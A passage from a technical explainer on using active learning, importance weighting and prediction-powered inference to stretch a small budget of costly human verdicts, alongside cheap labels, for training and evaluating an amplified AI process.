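In this example, the distance is 5.66, the largest possible for eight solutions. If seven solutions had reached 12 and one had reached 15, the distance would still be 5.66, because the true answer would again reverse every reward. But the entropy of the model's answers would fall from 0.95 bits to 0.54. A learner using entropy would rank the question with the 7–1 split lower, even though correcting it would change the training just as much.

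This measure can also undervalue questions on which the solutions agree. If all eight solutions say 12, they all get the same reward whatever the true answer is, so the distance is zero. That is reasonable for Wang and colleagues' training method, which learns only from differences between the solutions. A distilled model, however, trains directly on H's answer, so it could learn a lot from a verdict that contradicted all eight. The organisation could still value a verdict by how much it would change the training, but it would need a different formula.

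Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so CARE predicts the distance using two small classifiers trained on the true answers already collected. Their inputs are the network's internal activity, the length of the solutions and the distribution of final answers. The first classifier picks out questions on which the majority answer is probably right, and the model trains on these without their true answers. The second picks out the remaining questions where a true answer would make the most difference. CARE collects true answers for these and drops the rest from training.

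So only part of the gain over random selection comes from better choices. The other methods kept training on every majority answer they had not replaced, including the wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues removed those labels and trained only on the true answers, all of these methods improved. A rule that used the answer key to find the questions with the largest distance clearly beat random selection on the two larger models, but scored slightly lower on the smallest one (22.76 against 22.86) because many wrong labels remained in the training data. Better choices did help, since CARE got worse when random picks replaced its second classifier.

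A 20% budget would mean 20,000 verdicts, costing $8 million. The 50 or so surprises among the organisation's 500 random verdicts would give a classifier very little to learn from. The organisation might do better to train the classifier on errors in similar questions that have known answers, such as cost estimates for transit lines that cities have already built.

### The cost of waiting for answers

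An active learner has to wait for verdicts before it can choose more questions. This delay doesn't show up in the simulated studies because a program answers at once. Zhou and Biyik's Kalman filter took 12.1 minutes with chosen questions and 9.9 with random ones.

Batches shorten the wait but do not remove it. Suppose ten people judge the organisation's questions. After each batch, they wait four hours while the last verdicts come in, the model retrains and the learner scores the pool. At $80 an hour per person, each pause costs $3,200, as much as eight verdicts. The first batch has to be random because there are no verdicts yet to guide the selection. The last column shows how many verdicts on random questions each verdict from a later batch must be worth for the organisation to break even.

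| Questions per batch | Verdicts the budget buys | Break-even value of a chosen verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280 | 1.81 random verdicts |
| 50 | 436 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 468 | 1.09 |
| 250 | 492 | 1.03 |
| 500, all random | 500 | Nothing to recover |

With batches of 50, choosing has to make each verdict about 17% more useful just to make up for the pauses. Savings near the theoretical maximum would easily achieve that, but several of the experiments found no benefit. With only two batches, the pause adds almost no delay, so even a small improvement would be worthwhile, but the learner would have just one chance to use what it had learned.

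The organisation could also keep people busy by choosing the next batch before the current one is finished. The selection would then be based on slightly old information, so the new batch might include questions that pending verdicts will settle. To limit this overlap, the organisation could check for near-duplicates between new and unfinished questions as well as within the new batch.

In iterated amplification, the organisation must already stop after each round to train the new assistant. If it spreads its verdicts over six rounds, choosing about 83 questions at the start of each round would add little delay.

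### From quick labels to careful verdicts

The labels in these experiments came from contractors watching short clips, recorded choices between chatbot replies, a program, an AI judge or an answer key. None was a verdict that a person had worked out over several hours with AI assistants. The warnings about near-duplicates and weak early estimates should still apply to such verdicts, because those problems arise in the learner regardless of who answers the questions, but the savings are much less likely to be the same size.

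Errors in simulated labels are unusually easy for a learner to handle. Zhou and Biyik's program made its mistakes with the same formula that the learners used to interpret the labels, so most errors fell on pairs that were nearly equal. H's errors may follow a different pattern. If an assistant confidently gives H a wrong figure for the cost of a tunnel, H's verdict can be wrong even when one option is clearly better, and the same mistake may appear in every verdict about tunnels.

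Choosing difficult questions could make this worse. In the study by Shi and colleagues, help from an AI model lowered people's accuracy on questions that the model got wrong on its own. A learner that selects questions where the assistant is weak may therefore collect an unusually large share of H's worst verdicts.

Published averages also don't show how much single runs vary. Zhou and Biyik repeated each task 12 times, and Zhao and Jun averaged over 50 runs. The organisation can afford only one run with real verdicts, and a method that is slightly better on average could easily do worse in that run.

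It could first test the selection rules on fast labels. For $5,000, the price of about 12 verdicts, it could buy fast labels for 5,000 random questions and hide them from the learner. Each rule could then choose 500 of them to reveal, in batches, and the test could be repeated as many times as the computing budget allowed. If a rule kept losing to random selection, it would be a poor way to spend $400 a question. Even a rule that won could fail on the real verdicts, because the fast labels contain none of the surprises that H finds only after hours of work.

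## How is the bias from choosing questions corrected?

When a learner picks hard questions, the questions that receive verdicts no longer represent the pool. Suppose a tenth of the organisation's questions are doubtful, and the current model disagrees with the verdict on 40% of them. It disagrees on 2% of the rest, which are easy. (This assumes a more consistent H than the noise-ceiling example did.) Across the pool, the model's error rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.8%.

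If the learner uses 400 of its 500 verdicts on doubtful questions and 100 on easy ones, it should find about 160 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw error rate is then 162 out of 500, or 32.4%, more than five times the true rate.

The same distortion affects training. A second model might be wrong on 30% of the doubtful questions and 4% of the easy ones. Its error across the pool is 6.6%, which is worse than the first model's. But its error on the 500 verdicts is 24.8%, which is lower than the first model's, so a training procedure that minimises errors on those verdicts would select it.

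### Counting each verdict for the questions it represents

Let pᵢ be the probability that the learner queries question i, and let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on it, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a match. If the learner queries the question, it multiplies the loss by an *importance weight* of 1/pᵢ. If not, the question adds nothing. The average contribution is therefore

pᵢ × (1/pᵢ) × ℓᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = ℓᵢ

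Adding these contributions and dividing by the size of the pool gives the average loss on the whole pool.

In the example, the learner queries 400 of 10,000 doubtful questions, so each has a 0.04 probability of being queried and a weight of 25. It queries 100 of 90,000 easy questions, so each of those has a weight of 900. It finds 160 errors among the doubtful questions and 2 among the easy ones. The weighted number of errors is 160 × 25 + 2 × 900, or 5,800 in 100,000, which is the correct error rate of 5.8%.

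Weighting corrects the bias only if every question has some chance of being queried. If the learner never queried easy questions, the estimate would be 4.0%, which is 1.8 points too low, and no weights could correct it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that the shortfall equals the ignored questions' share of the average loss. A learner that always takes the highest-scoring questions has this problem, because every other question has a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing questions at random with higher probabilities for higher scores, or taking the highest-scoring question most of the time and occasionally picking any question at random.

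The formula also changes if the learner draws questions one at a time and never repeats one, because the probabilities shift with every draw. Farquhar and colleagues derive a weight for this case, which they call LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator). For the m-th of M verdicts from a pool of N questions, it is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the learner drew that question. A question drawn with the same probability as all the others gets a weight of exactly 1. If it was ten times as likely as under a uniform draw, its weight is about 0.1.

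### An algorithm that sets its own probabilities

The one-by-one algorithm of Beygelzimer and colleagues, mentioned earlier, uses these weights. For each question, it works through a list of candidate models as follows:

1. The learner compares the predictions of all the candidates still on the list.
2. It sets p to the largest difference in loss that any two of them could have on this question, on a scale from 0 to 1.
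3. With probability p, it buys a verdict and stores it with a weight of 1/p. Otherwise it moves on.
4. It calculates every candidate's average weighted loss so far, and the one with the lowest becomes the current model.
5. It discards any candidate whose loss exceeds the lowest by more than a margin Δ.

Here a probability of zero does no harm, because it means that all the remaining candidates have the same loss on the question.

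After t questions, the margin is

Δ = √((8/t) × ln(2t(t + 1)|H|²/δ))

where |H| is again the number of candidates and δ the acceptable risk of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never discards the best candidate, and its current model's loss is within about 2Δ of the best. No candidate has to match the process perfectly. Some earlier active learners lacked this protection and could settle on a poor model even with unlimited labels.

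The guarantee is weak at the organisation's scale. With 2²⁰ candidates and δ = 0.05, Δ stays above 1 for roughly the first 345 questions. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a match, no candidate can be more than 1 worse than the best, so the learner cannot discard any of them during those questions. It also has to buy a verdict whenever two candidates disagree. The organisation could therefore use about 345 of its 500 verdicts before it shortened the list. Even after all 100,000 questions, 2Δ would be 13 percentage points.

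Beygelzimer and colleagues used smaller margins in their experiments. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, their algorithm did about as well as a learner with all 2,000 labels while requesting fewer than a third of them. A simpler version, which measured disagreement among ten decision trees, used 40% to 82% of the labels on five standard datasets. Its error rates ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower than those of a learner with all the labels to 0.8 points higher. But the results for these five datasets don't include a learner trained on a random set of the same size, which might have done just as well.

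Theorists are still refining such guarantees. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives new bounds for the same kind of weighted active learning.

### Too much targeting is worse than none

A weighted estimate is right on average, but a single run can be far off. In the example, each error found on an easy question raises the estimate by 0.9 points, and the learner's 100 easy verdicts contain two such errors on average. There is a 13% chance that they contain none, which would put the estimate at about 4.0%, and a 14% chance that they contain at least four, which would put it at about 7.6% or higher.

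For groups with shares W of the pool, error rates e and n verdicts each, the standard error is the square root of the sum of W²e(1 − e)/n. Here that is

√(0.1² × 0.24/400 + 0.9² × 0.0196/100) = 1.3 points

A random sample of 500 questions would have a standard error of 1.0 points, so the organisation would have measured the error more precisely by picking questions at random. The last column of the table gives the number of verdicts on randomly picked questions needed to match each row's precision.

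| Doubtful / easy verdicts | Raw error | Standard error after weighting | Equivalent random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 450 | 5.8% | 0.9 points | 660 |
| 140 / 360 | 12.6% | 0.8 points | 890 |
| 250 / 250 | 21.0% | 0.9 points | 750 |
| 400 / 100 | 32.4% | 1.3 points | 330 |
| 450 / 50 | 36.2% | 1.8 points | 170 |
| 490 / 10 | 39.2% | 4.0 points | 34 |

The best split gives each group verdicts in proportion to W√(e(1 − e)), which is 0.049 for the doubtful questions and 0.126 for the easy ones. The doubtful group should therefore get 28% of the budget, or 140 verdicts. Although the model is wrong 20 times as often on doubtful questions, the learner should query them at only 3.5 times the rate of easy ones, compared with 36 times in the 400–100 split. Choosing questions becomes worse than random sampling once the doubtful group gets more than about 345 verdicts.

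*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives a similar rule for estimating an average answer with the help of a model's predictions. The probability of querying a question should be proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on that question. The organisation would then query doubtful questions at about 4.5 times the rate of easy ones, and its estimate would be almost as precise as with the best split.

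Both rules require error rates that nobody knows before the verdicts arrive. Li and colleagues illustrated the danger with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. They trained a model on a small dataset and sampled people more often when its predictions for them were uncertain. This gave less precise results than uniform sampling because the model's poor uncertainty estimates had produced some extreme probabilities.

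The organisation would have the same trouble if its model made confident errors more often than expected. If the error rate on easy questions were 10% instead of 2%, the 400–100 split would have a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for random sampling. The 140–360 split would still match random sampling, so a moderate split loses little precision when the guessed error rate is wrong.

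Li and colleagues recommend mixing the chosen probabilities with uniform ones:

mixed probability = (1 − ρ) × chosen probability + ρ × uniform probability

Setting ρ to 0.5 in the original example would change the 400–100 split to 225–275 and reduce the standard error from 1.3 to 0.8 points. ρ is chosen by estimating the model's errors and finding the mixture with the lowest variance. A more cautious version chooses ρ for the worst case within a limited amount of error in those estimates. On the survey data, this beat both uniform and ordinary active sampling. The proof that the mixture is no worse than either method alone applies only to large samples with accurate error estimates.

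### Floors and caps

Mixing in uniform queries also sets a floor under pᵢ, which limits the weights. A floor adds no bias as long as the weights use the actual probabilities, but it uses up verdicts. Beygelzimer and colleagues used a floor of 0.1 with their decision trees. On the organisation's pool, that would require at least 10,000 verdicts. A floor of 0.0025 would take 250, half the budget, and keep every weight at or below 400.

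With a floor of p_min, weighted learning provably needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary learning. That factor is 200 for a floor of 0.1 and 320,000 for a floor of 0.0025, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice with such a small label budget.

Clipping is a cheaper remedy: the learner replaces every weight above a cap with the cap itself. Liu and colleagues describe a related step in proximal policy optimization, a common way to train chatbots, which clips importance ratios to keep each update small. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but brings some of the bias back. For the 400–100 split, the effect would be:

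| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (no clipping) | 5.8% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 600 | 5.2% | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 300 | 4.6% | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared chance variation. A cap of 600 reduces it slightly, and a cap of 300 does not. But these figures assume that the easy questions really are easy. If the model were wrong on 10% of them, its true error rate would be 13%, but the estimate with a cap of 600 would average only 10%. Clipping therefore hides the most errors when the model is often confidently wrong.

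### Weights in neural networks

In training, weights matter when a model can't avoid every error, because they determine which errors it makes. Choosing between the two models at the start of this section meant choosing between fewer errors on doubtful questions and fewer on easy ones. If a network can fit all 500 verdicts, there is no such trade-off, and once its loss on every verdict is close to zero, multiplying some of those losses by 900 changes very little.

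Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, these class weights strongly affected how many images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks trained with very different class weights made similar predictions, even when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images.

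The explanation comes from simpler linear networks. If such a network can separate the two classes perfectly, training gradually moves the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. The boundary's final position depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this fading effect.

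Some training choices preserve part of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that it lasted longer with L2 regularization, which penalises large network parameters, but not with dropout. Stopping early also helps. When they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of the models trained with the heaviest weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so weights could still make a difference in ordinary use. But their influence would then depend on when training stops, which is unrelated to the probabilities they are supposed to correct.

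Even when weights affect the trained model, they may not improve it. Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively chosen examples with and without corrective weights. For linear regression, the weights brought the model close to what it would have learned from the whole pool. For neural networks that classified small images, the weights removed the bias in the estimated loss, but the trained models performed slightly worse or about the same.

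They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active selection favours hard examples, which pushes the loss up. Removing only the second bias leaves the first uncorrected. Their linear regression overfitted little, so the selection bias had little to offset. They therefore expect weights to help most when a model is unlikely to overfit, and when the pool is so unbalanced that a few unusual examples would otherwise dominate.

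### Evidence from pretrained models

Later experiments with pretrained models mostly concern rare groups in the training data, where weighting raises a similar problem. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) fine-tuned BERT and an image model, ConvNeXt-V2, to compare dropping examples from common groups, repeating examples from rare ones, and giving the rare ones larger weights. Repeating and weighting could both collapse in long training runs, probably because the models overfitted the few rare examples. Something similar could happen with the organisation's easy verdicts, since about two of them would contradict the current model and a network might memorise those two if each had a weight of 900.

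Dropping examples may work better for large networks. Byrd and Lipton found that it changed their networks' predictions, while weighting did not. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) recommends weighting for small models, because it uses all the data, and dropping examples for models large enough to fit all the data. But *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites work in which resampling and reweighting were both competitive on common benchmarks. It also cites a study of pretrained models in which fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset gave much more robust results than on a large unbalanced one.

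Dropping examples is expensive when each verdict costs $400. To make the split of 400 doubtful and 100 easy verdicts resemble the pool, the organisation would keep all 100 easy verdicts and only about 11 doubtful ones, discarding $155,600 worth of verdicts. With the split of 140 doubtful and 360 easy verdicts, it would keep 40 doubtful verdicts and discard 100, worth $40,000.

Weights can affect the fine-tuning of a larger language model. *PriFT* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions with a different weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Results were better when the weights came from the original pretrained model than when they came from the model being trained. But these weights reflected how well a model predicted each token, not how likely a learner was to query each question, so the experiment did not test bias correction.

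Because there is so little direct evidence, the organisation should probably train its network without weights and avoid extreme splits. In the 140–360 split, the largest weight is 3.5 times the smallest, so leaving the weights out distorts training much less than in the 400–100 split, where the ratio is 36.

### Weights for measuring a finished model

Weighting is much safer for measuring a model than for training one. The model is already fixed and has not trained on the test verdicts, so there is no overfitting for the selection bias to cancel. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the correction has little downside for measurement and usually helps.

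Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, using versions of Llama-2 and Gemma-3 with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A second model, the surrogate, predicted the label for each text from a few examples in its prompt. The learner then favoured texts where the surrogate's predictions implied a high loss for the model under test, and corrected the resulting bias with LURE weights.

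On four text classification tasks with budgets of up to 400 labels, Berrada and colleagues found that active testing lowered the median squared error of the estimate by 32% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 47% more labels to achieve the same reduction. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for testing a model ten times its size. On a harder set of exam questions, active testing still beat random sampling in most cases.

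The method failed in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the test of a model of the same size on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. Of the 136 reviews on which the tested model had a high loss, 67% were mislabelled, and removing all 136 solved the problem. A strong surrogate would predict almost no loss on such reviews, so they would rarely be chosen, and any that were would combine a large loss with a large weight. An occasional careless verdict from H on an easy question could distort the organisation's estimate in the same way.

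The organisation had considered keeping 100 verdicts for testing. In the running example, the standard error would be 2.3 points if the questions were chosen at random, and 1.7 points if 28 were doubtful and 72 were easy. Random selection would need 178 verdicts to be as precise, so the split saves 78 verdicts, or about $31,000. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the variance further by combining LURE weights with cheap predictions for the whole pool.

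In a real test, the organisation would not know the true error rates, so it would have to estimate the precision from the verdicts. Berrada and colleagues do this by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses and measuring how much their average varies. Their approximate 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time. The estimates were less reliable with fewer than 100 labels, which puts the organisation's test at the edge of the usable range.

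If the organisation records every pᵢ, it can reuse the test verdicts to measure later models that have not trained on them. The weights correct for how it chose the questions, whichever model it tests. But the split may suit a later model less well, because that model may get some of the heavily weighted questions wrong.

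## How can a few careful verdicts correct many cheap labels?

Weighting corrects for how the organisation chose its questions, but it doesn't use the $1 fast labels. If those labels tend to err in one direction, buying more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The organisation can estimate the size of that bias from questions that have both a fast label and a verdict.

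Suppose the organisation wants to know how often the amplified process would recommend building a proposed line. It collects fast labels for 12,500 random questions, and 62% of the labels are "yes". It also collects verdicts for a random 469 of these questions. On those 469, 61% of the fast labels and 52% of the verdicts are "yes". The share of "yes" among the fast labels is therefore about 9 points too high, and subtracting 9 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 53%.

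### Labels at several prices

A person might need several hours to evaluate a decision that a machine made in one second, as Christiano says in Davey's *Supervising AI Growth* (2016).

In the same year, Christiano proposed a way to combine a few labels of this kind with larger numbers of cheaper ones:

1. Arrange the kinds of label by price. Draw questions for each more expensive kind at random, with a known probability.
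2. Train models to predict the better labels from the cheaper ones.
3. Start the estimate for every question with the prediction based on its cheapest label.
4. Where a better label exists, calculate the error it reveals in the earlier prediction. Divide that error by the probability of having the better label, and add the result to the estimate.

For example, let 1 mean "build" and 0 mean "don't build". An AI model's quick answer leads to a predicted verdict of 0.7. One question in 20 also gets a half-hour human review, which in this case lowers the prediction to 0.5. One in 200 gets a full verdict, which turns out to be 0. The estimate for a question with all three labels is

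0.7 + (0.5 − 0.7) × 20 + (0 − 0.5) × 200 = −103.3

That is absurd as an answer to one question, but over many questions like this one, the second term averages −0.2 and the third −0.5, so the estimates average to the correct value of 0. The reviews help because they outnumber the verdicts ten to one, so they measure part of the error more precisely.

With only fast labels and verdicts, the scheme has two levels. Let f be the prediction based on the fast label, y the verdict, and ε the probability that a question gets a verdict. The estimate is f + (y − f)/ε where a verdict exists and f elsewhere. Its average is

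ε × [f + (y − f)/ε] + (1 − ε) × f = f + (y − f) = y

The prediction cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased however bad f is. The prediction for a question only has to be fixed before the verdict on that question arrives, and whether the question is drawn must not depend on what its verdict would be.

An inaccurate f still makes the estimate less stable. When ε is 0.5%, a prediction error of 1 changes the estimate for a queried question by 200, while an error of 0.1 changes it by 20. If f is 0 everywhere, the formula becomes ordinary importance weighting.

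### Older versions of the same correction

Survey statisticians use a similar method, two-phase sampling, in which they take a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a random part of it. Statisticians who work on missing data have a *doubly robust* version, whose estimates are right on average if either the predictions or the assumed probabilities of getting a careful verdict are right. The organisation sets those probabilities, so it does not need to trust the fast labels.

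Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted the correction to predictions from any machine-learning model. They average the predictions over a large unlabelled sample and subtract their average error on a small labelled one. In the example, that is 62% minus 9 points. The method also gives a 95% confidence interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − y)/n + variance of f/N)

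Here n is the number of questions with true labels and N is the number in the separate unlabelled sample. The first term is small if the predictions are accurate, because f − y then varies little, and the second is small because N is large. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to data from proteomics, astronomy, ecology and other fields.

However, subtracting the full error can be worse than ignoring the predictions. If the predictions f and the verdicts y have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of f − y is 2(1 − ρ) times that of y, so the differences vary more than the verdicts when ρ is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the predictions by a number λ, set automatically. The estimate uses only the verdicts when λ = 0 and applies the full correction when λ = 1.

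### How many of each label to buy

Let σ² be the variance of the verdicts, and let N now count all questions with fast labels, including the n that also have verdicts. A regression line splits each verdict into a part that the fast label predicts and a remainder. The predicted part has variance ρ²σ², and the remainder has variance (1 − ρ²)σ². With the best λ, the estimator averages the predicted part over all N questions but the remainder over only n. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

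variance = σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

Under a fixed budget, the best split is the one at which another dollar would reduce the variance equally whichever label it bought. This gives

N/n = √(ρ²c_slow/((1 − ρ²)c_fast))

where c_slow and c_fast are the two prices. With ρ = 0.8 and prices of $400 and $1, the organisation should buy about 27 fast labels per verdict. Its $200,000 then pays for the 469 verdicts and 12,500 fast labels in the opening example. Together they are as informative about the average as 1,220 verdicts alone, which would cost $488,000. If about half the verdicts are "yes", the 95% interval shrinks from ±4.4 points with 500 verdicts to ±2.8.

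| Correlation ρ | Verdicts | Fast labels | Equivalent verdicts alone | Gain over 500 verdicts | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 492 | 3,100 | 533 | 1.07 times | 1.10 times |
| 0.5 | 486 | 5,600 | 630 | 1.26 times | 1.33 times |
| 0.7 | 477 | 9,300 | 891 | 1.78 times | 1.96 times |
| 0.8 | 469 | 12,500 | 1,220 | 2.44 times | 2.78 times |
| 0.9 | 453 | 18,700 | 2,160 | 4.32 times | 5.26 times |

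The last column is 1/(1 − ρ²), the gain if fast labels were free and unlimited. The gain is limited because even then, fast labels could not reduce the variance that comes from the remainder. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for yes-or-no scores on randomly drawn questions, no other unbiased method can beat this limit without modelling how the scores depend on the question.

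Buying too many fast labels can be an expensive mistake. If the organisation bought one for every question in the pool, it would have $100,000 left for 250 verdicts. At a correlation of ρ = 0.8, that combination would be worth about 690 verdicts with no fast labels. At ρ = 0.5, it would be worth only 333, and spending the whole budget on verdicts would have been better. Below a correlation of about 0.1, even the best mixture is no better than verdicts alone.

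A correlation of 0.8 is also optimistic. If half the verdicts and half the fast labels are "yes", the two must agree on 90% of questions to reach it, compared with 75% for a correlation of 0.5. In the noise-ceiling example, two runs of the amplified process agreed 82% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between runs. A fast label made independently of a particular run can then have a correlation of at most √0.64, or 0.8, with that run's verdict. The gain of 2.44 is therefore the most the organisation could expect with such an inconsistent H, unless it also chose its questions.

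### Choosing where to seek verdicts

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines the correction with active selection. It replaces the constant ε with a probability π that depends on the question, so a question with a verdict contributes f + (y − f)/π and one without contributes f. If π is the same for every question, this is prediction-powered inference.

The best π follows the same rule as Li and colleagues. If the organisation used the model's answers from the previous section's example as f, 500 random verdicts would correct the average with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Querying doubtful questions at 4.5 times the rate of easy ones would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, which would otherwise take about 800 random verdicts.

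Zrnic and Candès tested the method on existing data by hiding the true labels and revealing each one only when the method selected it. The table shows how many fewer labels the method needed for a confidence interval of the same width.

| Quantity to estimate | Saved compared with random labels alone | Saved compared with random labels plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's post-election messaging | Over 85% | About 25% |
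| Approval of Donald Trump's post-election messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relation between age and income in California | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20–25% |

In the survey and protein tests, most of the saving came from having predictions at all, and choosing the questions added less. But these figures leave out what was needed to produce the predictions. For the survey and income data, Zrnic and Candès trained the prediction model on half of the dataset and did not count those labels against the budget. An organisation that starts without verdicts has no labelled data to train such a model on.

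They also tried starting the survey model with only 10 labelled examples, and choosing questions with that model could be worse than drawing them at random. When they updated the model after every 100 new responses, choosing saved about 30% to 35% of the labels compared with random selection and the original model. The updates do not bias the estimate as long as the model and each question's selection probability are fixed before that question's label arrives. With 500 verdicts, though, only four updates would come early enough to affect the organisation's choices.

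*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) extends the approach to any pair of raters with different prices, such as a small and a large AI model. A policy determines from each question whether to buy the expensive rating. In the paper's tests, success depended on the cheap rater's overall error, the variance of the expensive ratings, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors were spread over the questions, since selection can't help if the cheap rater is equally unreliable on all of them.

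### Training a model with the correction

A model has to answer individual questions, so a correct average is not enough. But training works by minimising an average loss, and the same correction applies to that average. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, calculate three averages and combine them as follows:

corrected loss = (loss on the cheap labels, over all questions) − (loss on the cheap labels, over questions with true labels) + (loss on the true labels, over the same questions)

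Mixing both kinds of label would give the verdicts little influence, because they would make up only 469 of the 12,500 labelled questions, less than 4%. The model would largely reproduce the fast labels' mistakes. In the corrected loss, if the fast labels are perfect, the last two terms cancel and the model trains on all 12,500 questions. If the fast labels are useless, the first two terms cancel on average, and the model trains on just the 469 verdicts.

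Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the corrected loss leads towards the right settings as both datasets grow, whatever the quality of the cheap labels. But the mixed loss can stay wrong even with unlimited data. Their correction assumes that the questions with true labels are a random sample. If the organisation selected them unevenly, it would need to add importance weights to the last two terms.

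When Zhu and colleagues minimised the corrected loss directly, training could become unstable, probably because of the minus sign in the loss. Where the fast label is "yes" and the verdict is "no", the loss falls as the model gives "yes" a lower probability. A network that memorises the question can keep lowering its loss by pushing that probability closer to zero, without learning anything about other questions. Zhu and colleagues avoided the instability by training mostly on fast labels at first and gradually increasing the weight of the correction.

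On 120,000 images in 100 categories, the corrected loss beat simple mixing by 5.5 percentage points when 20% of the images had true labels, and by 5.3 points when 80% did. The next table gives the accuracy of models trained on 10,000 images.

| Images with true labels | True labels only | Simple mixture | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.72% | 2.73% | 2.75% |
| 500 | 3.92% | 4.27% | 4.89% |
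| 1,000 | 6.76% | 7.65% | 8.01% |
| 2,000 | 12.30% | 13.94% | 13.50% |
| 5,000 | 20.69% | 24.90% | 25.31% |
| 10,000 | 31.07% | 34.33% | 34.01% |

At 500 labels, the size of the organisation's budget, the correction improved a very poor model by about one point. With 100 labels, one for each category, it made no real difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that so few true labels are not enough to estimate the last term well.

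Zhu and colleagues also trained models to detect objects in driving scenes. The correction helped when 1/24 or 1/16 of the labels were available, but did slightly worse than simple mixing when a quarter were available. The teacher that produced the cheap labels in this test had learned only from the same true labels. Fast labels from a hurried person or a pretrained language model might add more information. They left applying their loss to model distillation for future work, so their results are only indirect evidence about a distilled model.

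### Few verdicts, reused verdicts and missing verdicts

The variance formula assumes that the organisation knows the best λ. In practice, the organisation has to estimate λ from the same few verdicts, which adds noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. But that guarantee does not cover a λ fitted to the verdicts.

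*No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses this problem for small samples. If the correlation is zero, tuning λ always makes the estimate worse than using the verdicts alone. Otherwise, the fast labels help only above a minimum number of verdicts. For normally distributed data and a λ equal to the slope of a fitted regression line, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2) with n verdicts and unlimited fast labels. With 469 verdicts, the threshold is only 0.05. But if the organisation wanted a separate estimate for tunnels and had 20 verdicts on them, the correlation would have to exceed 0.24 for the fast labels to help.

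The organisation will also underestimate the predictor's error if it uses the same verdicts to train the predictor and to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with housing prices. Reusing the training data produced confidence intervals so narrow that they contained the true value less often than they should have.

The organisation could use every verdict for both training and correction by following the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). It would split the verdicts into five groups of about 94, train five predictors, each on four of the groups, and measure each predictor's errors on the group it was not trained on. If it instead reserved half of the verdicts for correction, it could train on only the other half. Zrnic and Candès found that their method consistently gave more precise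 results than setting some labels aside for training.

None of these methods can correct for missing verdicts when a verdict's chance of being missing depends on what it would have been. Suppose H tends to give up on proposals with complicated tunnels, most of which would have received a "no". The finished verdicts would then be too favourable, and so would the correction based on them. Song and colleagues found that every method they tested was biased in such cases, including the one that used only true labels. The organisation should therefore record abandoned questions and, if it can, pay someone to finish a random sample of them.

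*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead models the two kinds of error a cheap judge can make. A judge's true positive rate is how often it answers "yes" when the right answer is "yes", and its false positive rate is how often it answers "yes" when the right answer is "no". If these rates are 90% and 20%, and 60% of the judge's answers are "yes", the true share of "yes" answers is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 57%.

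This calculation is inaccurate if the error rates come from easier questions than the ones in the pool. The 2026 paper therefore includes a version that lets the rates differ between groups of outputs. The organisation would then have to estimate two error rates per group from its small supply of verdicts.

### When the cheap judge is no better than the model

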